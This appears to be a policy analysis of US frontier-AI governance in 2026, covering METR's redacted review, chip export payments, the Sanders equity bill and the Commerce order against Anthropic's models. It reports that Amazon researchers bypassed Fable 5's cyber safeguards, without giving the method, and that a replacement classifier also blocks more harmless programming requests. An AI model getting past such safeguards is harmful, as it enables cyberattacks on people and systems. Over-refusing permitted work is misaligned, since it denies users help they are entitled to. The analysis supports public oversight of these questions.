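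METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

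However, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

The government gives the same reason for withholding chips from China. If the redacted pages described how Anthropic divides its compute between kinds of training, or which research tasks Claude does best, publishing them could have saved a Chinese developer months of experiments. That would undermine the chip controls by helping the developer make better use of the chips it already has.

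The phrase "other AI developers" also includes OpenAI and Google. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company therefore also had ordinary business reasons for secrecy. A redaction that slows down DeepSeek looks the same as one that slows down Google. The government has a reason to support slowing down DeepSeek, but slowing down Google only helps Anthropic against American competition.

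### What confidential review can and cannot assure

METR's agreement with Anthropic shows how a confidential review can still be useful. Anthropic could remove evidence, but METR could say that evidence had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR could also freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell where the gaps are.

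The review also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

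The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it sounded more certain than the private one. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold, which readers could not have learned from the public report alone.

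Even so, the public has to trust METR's judgment. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Another expert might read the same data differently, but no other outside expert can see it. A reviewer that works mainly from a company's data and interviews also can't be sure the company has shown it everything. The California and Illinois laws give some protection to employees who report such omissions, but New York's final law left this protection out.

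The arrangement also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, although they give it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic invited METR in and could decline to do so next year. A company that expects a bad result has good reason not to ask for a review.

The FRONTIER Act would improve on this. A very large developer would have to give its licensed reviewer unredacted records, and the reviewer would have to report any serious limits on its access. The reviewer would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer could still redact what it published, but it would have to explain why and send the department the full version. Under California's law, a developer keeps the redacted information for five years but doesn't have to send it to anyone.

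The bill seems inconsistent about the yearly audit. Its general rule gives the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions, but the section on audits gives the department only the redacted report. Congress should fix this, because officials would otherwise see no more of the report than the public does. The developer would also choose and pay the auditor. The bill forbids tying the payment to the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

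Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full METR report, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could read the evidence in a closed session. The public still could not check METR's reasoning, but elected officials from both parties could say whether the redactions were reasonable.

Publishing the evidence later would also help. If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, their models will often already be able to do what Anthropic's could do a year ago. The law could require a developer to publish redacted material after a year unless the government agreed that it was still sensitive. Some training methods stay valuable for longer, and the government should let developers keep those secret. But test scores and estimates of research speed go out of date quickly, and they are much of what the public would need to check a review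 like METR's.

### What compliance costs

The state laws are too new to provide much evidence on compliance costs. California's has been in force for less than a year, and the other two have not taken effect. The three are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, so a developer can do most of the compliance work once. A single federal law would remove some of the remaining duplication, mainly in audits, incident reports and fees.

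Disclosure appears to cost a frontier developer little. BIS estimated that the quarterly reports it proposed in 2024 would take all the affected companies combined about 5,000 hours a year, or $1 million at $200 an hour. METR's review took about half a year of one person's work, which would cost roughly $250,000 at $500,000 a year for salary and overhead. Neither figure covers every cost. BIS was estimating the burden of its own rule, and METR's figure excludes the time Anthropic's staff spent finding data, answering questions and deciding what to redact.

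Delay could be a greater burden than paperwork. The FRONTIER Act allows a developer to release a model on the same day it publishes its report, so disclosure alone need not delay a release. Mandatory testing would delay releases if the government had too few testers and models had to wait.

### Whether the rules entrench large firms

Critics say that safety rules protect large companies, because a small competitor has to pay for the same lawyers and tests out of much less revenue. They are partly right. Scott Alexander allowed $25 million a year for a large company's safety testing. That is less than 0.1 percent of the budget of a company spending $30 billion a year on AI, but 7.5 percent for one spending about $333 million, which would only just count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act.

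That probably overstates the burden on the smaller company, because the bill would exempt it from the licensed reviewer requirement, which is likely to be the most expensive one. Very small companies would mostly have no duties. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, or around $140 million at $2 an hour. For a startup that can't afford that, the price of chips is a much bigger obstacle to competing with OpenAI than a disclosure law.

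The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, shows what can happen without such exemptions, because it applied to small companies as well as large ones. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers. Websites tended to drop the smaller suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. This is a good reason to keep thresholds high, but a weak argument against laws that apply to only a few very large developers.

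OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and effects on open-source work. The two developers might support it because they expect it to hold back competitors, or because it requires little beyond what they already do. In the second case, both their advantage and the public benefit would be small.

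Startups that modify other companies' models have more reason to worry. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's compute includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. A strict regulator could decide that a startup making small changes to someone else's open frontier model had become a frontier developer. The startup would then have to publish a report on each new model and file incident reports, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress could prevent this by counting only the compute the startup itself used.

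The licensed reviewers may also be scarce, because they must be independent of the AI industry and most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked in it or with it. If there are only two or three qualified reviewers, the biggest developers could book them first, and a new competitor that grew large enough to need one might have to wait. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on the supply and independence of reviewers. Postponing a new competitor's deadline until a licensed reviewer was available would be a better safeguard.

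## Payments, ownership and access

Disclosure is a small burden for a frontier developer. Other proposals, which would have AI companies give the public money, shares, computing power or access to their models, could be very expensive for them. Hardly anyone proposes these as conditions of export-control protection. The US government has taken money in connection with export controls, but it charged Nvidia for permission to sell chips to China and charged nothing to the model developers that benefit when BIS refuses that permission.

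### The 15 percent share of H20 sales

In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China if the company gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. AMD got the same terms for its MI308 chip. The companies would owe this share even if they made no profit on the sales. Trump said he wanted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to "pay us as a country something". *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026) cites this remark as evidence that the payment had no security purpose.

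The deal was informal. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. The Commerce Department was still working out the legal details after Trump announced the deal, and it is unclear whether Nvidia ever paid anything.

Former officials pointed to the Export Control Reform Act, which forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The Constitution's Export Clause also forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. Derek Scissors of AEI told Fortune (2025) that a 15 percent share of sales revenue was plainly a tax, whatever the government called it. The ban on license fees was the stronger objection, because the H20s would have gone to China from Taiwan, and Dong notes that some court decisions apply the Export Clause only to goods leaving American soil.

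### The 25 percent duty on the H200

For the H200, the government charged 25 percent and collected it as an import tariff, although the chips were going to China:

1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships them to the United States.
2. The importer pays a duty of 25 percent of their value when they arrive.
3. An American laboratory tests them, as BIS's license policy requires.
4. Nvidia exports them to China under its license.

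Importers can often get a refund of duty on goods they re-export, but White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that this duty allows no refund. Chips for American data centers, startups, research and most other domestic uses are exempt. The duty therefore falls almost entirely on chips bound for China, which importers would have no reason to bring into the United States without the testing rule.

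Trump imposed the tariff in January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out the arguments on each side:

| Legal question | Against the duty | For the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Does Section 232 allow it? | It raises money from exports and does nothing to reduce imports | It encourages companies to make chips in the United States, and courts have often deferred to presidents on tariffs |
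| Is it a forbidden license fee? | Trump announced the payment and the licenses as one deal | A different law imposes it, and American-made chips could go to China without paying it |
| Is it a tax on exports? | The chips enter the country only so that they can leave it | Importers pay on arrival, and some chips for domestic use might also be liable |

Sending the chips through the United States let officials call the charge an import tariff. But it also meant that the chips left for China from the United States, so the Export Clause clearly applies if a court decides that the charge is really a tax on exports.

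The Supreme Court allows user fees, which pay for a service the government provides to an exporter, but the fee has to match the exporter's use of the service. Reviewing a license for 10,000 chips probably takes little more work than reviewing one for 1,000, yet the duty is ten times as large. The government does not appear to have defended the duty as a user fee.

Dong thinks the arrangement is illegal, while the Congressional Research Service calls the main questions debatable or uncertain. Dong's argument seems stronger on the license fee, because Congress wrote the ban broadly and the tariff has almost no effect apart from the licenses. But a court may never decide, because Nvidia has little reason to sue when the government could respond by refusing its licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in a Delaware court in January 2026, but only for access to company records.

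Dong argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could sue, because the licensed chips strengthen their Chinese competitors. The H200 duty is therefore very different from a charge for protection. When BIS grants a license, Nvidia pays the government and the developers lose some of their protection. Under a charge for protection, the developers would pay while BIS refused the licenses.

### What the duty has raised

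Nvidia's sales suggest that at most about $820 million in duty was collected from the company over the two quarters ending in October 2026. In the second quarter, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, so a 25 percent duty on their full sale price would be $600 million. In the first, sales of H200s to China were less than 1 percent of data-center revenue of $89 billion, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), so the duty would be less than $223 million. The total would be lower if customs valued the chips below their sale price.

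That income has probably stopped. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since halted the shipments and left them out of its forecast. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by late August, though the United States was willing to let each Chinese company buy up to 100,000.

### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to own half of every large AI company. In June 2026, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. They would pay in shares, which would go into a national investment fund.

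Under the bill, a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would also have to give the government an equal number, although Sanders calls the measure a one-time tax.

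If the government's stake stayed at half whenever a company issued new shares, raising money would be expensive for the private shareholders. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares, making it worth $110 billion. The government's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion and the new investors hold $10 billion, so the original private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion before the company spends any of the new money. This could matter a great deal to developers that pay for training by selling shares.

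A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would vote the government's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests. With exactly half the votes, the government could block a decision but would need other shareholders' support to pass one. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

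Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly payout of 5 percent would give every American more than $1,000. That payout would total $350 billion a year. Sanders told Roll Call (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026) that the money would come from dividends, because the fund could not sell its shares. But the fund would own only half of the companies, and the other shareholders would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Nvidia, by far the most profitable of the chip sellers, earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, or about $261 billion a year at that rate. Many of the other companies lose money. The fund might therefore be unable to pay $1,000 a person for years, even if its shares were worth trillions of dollars.

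In the Senate speech *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders (2026) argued that the public should share in the wealth from AI because companies had built it from humanity's books, art, computer code and conversations without permission or payment. This justification does not depend on restricting chip sales to China, and export controls do not appear in the bill's findings.

A charge for protection would also have to treat Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, differently from Anthropic. Under the bill, both would owe the same 50 percent.

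The bill has little chance of passing. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the day he introduced it, when the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. Republicans control Congress, though some may like a milder version.

### Objections to public ownership

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) argues that the bill defeats its own purpose, because directors who vote against a company's financial interests will reduce the fund's value. Sanders openly wants the power to stop harmful projects as well as the money, and the two aims do conflict. A supporter could still accept a smaller fund in return for that power, but would then find it harder to promise voters $1,000 a year.

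The American Action Forum worries about the same owner having directors on every company's board. The bill would forbid the commission to coordinate competitors, but its directors at OpenAI and Anthropic would have identical goals. It is unclear whether they would break this rule if they all voted to delay new models for safety reasons. The forum also expects companies to use their government directors to lobby for barriers against new competitors.

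The public might also have to rescue a failing company. The bill bans bailouts from the fund, but Congress could find the money elsewhere. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* points out that the government repeatedly rescued federally sponsored lenders after saying it did not guarantee their debt. R Street is wrong, though, that the bill would tax gross receipts and leave companies with less cash to reinvest. Gross receipts only determine which companies are covered, and those companies would pay the tax in shares.

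Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects Sanders's comparison with the oil funds of Norway and Alaska because those governments already owned or controlled the oil. He also doubts that the government can neutrally regulate companies it partly owns, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The second objection applies to smaller stakes too.

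Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a share in AI's growth, and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". Like Sanders, they justify public stakes by the wealth AI may create or the jobs it may destroy. A 5 percent stake would give the government much less control than Sanders wants, but the government would still profit when the developers did.

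### Fees, profit shares and equity

Ideally, a charge for protection would rise and fall with the benefit a developer receives. In a hypothetical example, three developers would each make a yearly profit of $5 billion without export controls. The controls add $5 billion to the first developer's yearly profit, $1 billion to the second's and nothing to the third's. Investors value each company at 20 times its yearly profit and expect the controls to last.

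| Invented figures | Large rent | Small rent | No rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit without controls | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Rent from controls | $5 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Fixed yearly fee | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 10 percent of yearly profit | $1 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Value of a 10 percent stake | $20 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion |
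| 35 percent of rent, if known | $1.75 billion | $0.35 billion | $0 |

The fixed fee, the profit share and the charge on rent would each raise $2.1 billion a year, but only the charge on rent depends solely on the benefit developers get from protection. The fee stays the same whatever the benefit. The profit share rises by 10 cents for every dollar of rent, but $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion it raises comes from profits the developers would have made without protection.

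The value of a stake depends on what investors expect. If they thought the controls would end after a year, the first company would be worth about $105 billion, and a 10 percent stake in it would be worth $10.5 billion, hardly more than the same stake in the company that gained nothing. The government would also receive no cash until the company paid a dividend or the government sold its shares.

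However, a stake works better than a profit share when a developer is losing money. Suppose a fourth developer would lose $8 billion a year without the controls and loses $3 billion with them. It gains $5 billion a year, as much as the first developer, but has no profit to share. A stake in it could still be valuable if investors expected profits later. This example is realistic, since R Street cites leaked accounts showing large losses at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025.

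The charge on rent would be fairest, but nobody can calculate it. A tax official could see that the second developer made $6 billion, but not that it would have made $5 billion without the controls. If reasonable estimates of that second figure ranged from $4 billion to $6 billion, the rent could be anything from zero to $2 billion. To narrow the range, the official would have to know what chips would have cost, how good Chinese models would have become and how many customers would have switched to them. The developer would have a strong incentive to argue that it would have made just as much without the controls.

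Some of the benefit would also never appear in the developer's profits, because it might go to cloud companies or customers, or the developer might spend it on researchers' salaries or a larger model.

If Congress wants money from frontier developers, an ordinary tax on the profits of large AI companies would be more practical than a charge based on an estimate of how much export controls protect them. It would also avoid the main constitutional problem with the chip payments, since the Supreme Court has allowed a general net income tax even on a company that mostly exports. A fixed fee makes more sense for covering a known cost, as with New York's charge for overseeing large developers.

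### Whether the money changes the controls

A government that takes a percentage of chip sales to China loses money when it tightens export controls. It also earns more from expensive chips, which are usually more powerful. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the H20 deal on these grounds. He said in a statement quoted by Windows Central that if the chips were dangerous, the government should prohibit their sale rather than profit from it.

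So far, the sums seem too small to have much effect on policy. Even if every quarter matched Nvidia's best, the H200 duty would raise about $2.4 billion a year, while the US government spends around $7 trillion. If Nvidia could sell its best chips freely and captured the whole $50 billion Chinese market that Huang has described, a 25 percent charge would raise $12.5 billion. That would still be a small part of the budget, but a president might value it as a visible success.

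The timing does not show whether the government loosened the controls to raise money either. It loosened the controls on both chips as it asked for money, and CSIS published Howell's view that raising revenue was one reason for the change. But Sacks and others in the administration wanted to allow the sales anyway, so the payment may have been a way to make an unpopular decision look better. The government also tightened some controls while it collected the duty, through the November rule on remote access. This is weak evidence that the payments did not influence the controls, though, because the rule did not reduce licensed H200 sales and might even encourage Chinese companies to buy more H200s.

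A share of developers' profits might instead lead the government to keep the controls after the security reason for them had gone, because it would earn more while Chinese competitors were weak. It might also be more inclined to support a ban on Chinese models. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition, for which a 5 percent stake would be a fairly low price.

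Sanders's fund would have much more to lose. If ending chip controls reduced its value by 5 percent, it would lose $350 billion, as much as it would pay the public in a year. But the fund would also own half of Nvidia, which would gain sales in China. The gains and losses might largely cancel out, so owning shares across the industry could distort export policy less than owning shares only in the developers.

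The government could limit these incentives by keeping the money out of licensing agencies' budgets and keeping officials who manage the shares out of licensing decisions. Neither measure would stop a president who wanted a deal. A fixed fee is safer than a percentage, provided developers still owe it after the controls end.

### Access and public computing

Developers could instead share the computing power that the controls help them obtain. A rule might require each large developer to give 1 percent of its capacity to a public program, where universities and small firms would apply for time. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s would provide 10,000. This would match one part of the benefit, access to chips, more closely than a cash payment does, because a developer that got more chips would have to share more of them.

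IFP wants to expand the National AI Research Resource, the federal computing program for researchers, to offer free or subsidized hosting for open models made by American researchers, startups and small companies. Hosting a little-used model is expensive for a small organization because it pays for the machines even when they are idle. IFP wants this done in partnership with industry to help American open models compete with foreign ones. It does not present the hosting as something companies owe in return for chip controls.

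Access to the models would be cheaper to provide. A developer could give approved researchers free use of its models, or provide a secure setting where they could study versions without the usual safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" under which developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. They justified it by the need for independent safety research, a reason unrelated to China.

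Both kinds of access create security problems. The Chinese companies accused of distilling Claude used thousands of false accounts, and a free program for researchers would give such companies another identity to fake. The program would need to check applicants and limit unusual use. Startups would be harder to include than universities, because a developer might reasonably object to giving computing power to a future competitor.

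### Limits on price and refusal of service

A protected developer could charge more or refuse to serve a customer it sees as a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was buying the coding company. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed applying rules from utilities and transport to AI, including a duty to serve customers without discrimination. Their proposal addresses concentration in the AI industry, not protection from foreign competitors.

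Under such a rule, a developer would publish its terms and offer them to any lawful customer. The rule would need exceptions for security, since Anthropic had good reason to limit a model with dangerous hacking abilities to selected partners. Regulators would then have to decide whether each refusal was meant to protect safety or to hurt a competitor.

Price caps would be harder to get right. Regulators can set the price of electricity because one unit is much like another, but a new model may be better than the last one and cost less to run. A cap that was too low would also create queues if computing power was short. The government has little reason to set prices now, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are competing for customers. The case for caps would be stronger if two of them merged or the government banned Chinese models.

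### Security against theft

Export-control protection could come with the same security requirements that IFP would attach to federal help with data centers. IFP's plan covers clusters of at least five gigawatts in special zones, and companies would have to protect these clusters against foreign governments.

IFP would start with existing federal standards for defense contractors and cloud services, but says these aren't enough to stop the most capable attackers. The government would therefore help companies screen staff, design their defenses and test them by trying to break in. It would also build a highly secure data center as a pilot.

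Some of the technology needed for complete protection did not exist when IFP wrote its plan in 2025. Nvidia's newest chips could protect data while a program was using it, but only within a single server rack, and a frontier model may run across many racks. Leading chips were also vulnerable to someone who could physically open them. Companies could not obey a law that demanded complete protection at once. Congress could instead require the measures that already work and add others as companies show they can use them at scale.

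## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide and restored them about 18 days later, after making several promises to the government. Developers don't usually hold an export license that the government could attach conditions to. Here, the government created a license requirement and then negotiated the terms for removing it.

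### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for cyber defense.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

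Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a license before exporting the models to any country or giving any foreign person access to them (Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own employees.

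Blocking users outside the United States would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston is also a foreign person. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). He also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. Until then, the order may have kept some of the people best able to fix the problem from using the model. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

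By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

### Where the accounts conflict

Officials say Anthropic could have avoided the order. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused.

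Anthropic did not mention any such request in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. It called the order a misunderstanding and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a problem. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. These accounts can all be true, since officials may have approved the model and then changed their minds when they heard from Amazon. But if the evidence was only verbal, Anthropic's refusal was more reasonable than Sacks made it sound.

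They also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said at first that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

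The public evidence favors Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic. The government has not published any tests. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When lawmakers asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the federal testing body. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view after the order, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. Still, Kessler's answer would be more convincing if a written finding supported it.

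Officials gave different conditions for ending the restrictions, and Anthropic could act on only one of them. One official told Axios on June 12 that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps in a few weeks. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration hoped to lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Officials may also have issued the order because they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this fear, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

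### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the department require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

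The regulation is a poor fit for an order that covered every foreign person, including Canadians. But an order limited to the listed countries might have achieved little, because a foreign intelligence service could use false accounts in another country.

The larger question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three things the government might be trying to control.

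The weights are the clearest case, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them.

Export rules cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might be covered. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. He also did not say which controlled items the answers would help anyone build.

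**Access to the running model.** A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. A Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has also issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside export controls. The House voted for the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests many lawmakers thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

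The government's best reply is that giving a foreign company access to a model may amount to giving it the technology, because of distillation. The Harvard essay responds with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it, but BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

This is a good legal answer, though it doesn't remove the practical worry. Anthropic itself had complained to senators about Alibaba's distillation two days before the order. Still, the government's case looks strong for weights but weak for ordinary use of a hosted model. BIS didn't rely on the broader theory in its November rule on chip rental either, since it covers only the supply of chips.

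Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority and that Congress must clearly approve such a major policy. The government lifted the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to block. Legion could reply that the dispute isn't over because Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls.

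### How the letter works without published criteria

An is-informed letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and BIS has also used such letters to stop chip sales. Nvidia can compare a chip's processing score with a limit, but Anthropic had no equivalent number for a model. The letter also did not give details of the security concern, so Anthropic could not tell from it what would count as a fix.

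On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the order, who would decide, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

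Kessler later confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, and said is-informed letters didn't need their approval. That may be true of letters under the BIS regulation, but it doesn't fully answer the lawmakers' question, because Lutnick also relied on the statute's provision for emerging technologies.

The letter also affected other developers. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in Trump's June 2 order. A developer can still decline the review, but it now has to consider that BIS might restrict its models.

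OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without a public order. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It described this as a short-term step toward wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but the order on Anthropic two weeks earlier gave it good reason not to refuse.

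### Michael's statement and the Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the threat more explicit. An interviewer from The Information asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he said they were. He added that the government had other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

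Lutnick had justified the June order by citing the risk that two particular models would reach foreign military-intelligence users. Michael described a general penalty for companies that don't cooperate. Such a penalty is harder to defend under a statute about exports, and a developer's lawyers would probably quote Michael if the government issued another such order.

Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). One of its jobs is to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, which Trump has called "morally binding". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may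 let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

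Even so, the leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is building a system for developers to report security breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force can't fine a company that fails to report, but Commerce can send it a letter.

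This would be a much heavier penalty than those in the state transparency laws. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue would lose about $150 million if its sales fell by a tenth for 18 days, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. But California's law also specifies which incidents developers must report and by when.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He said Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

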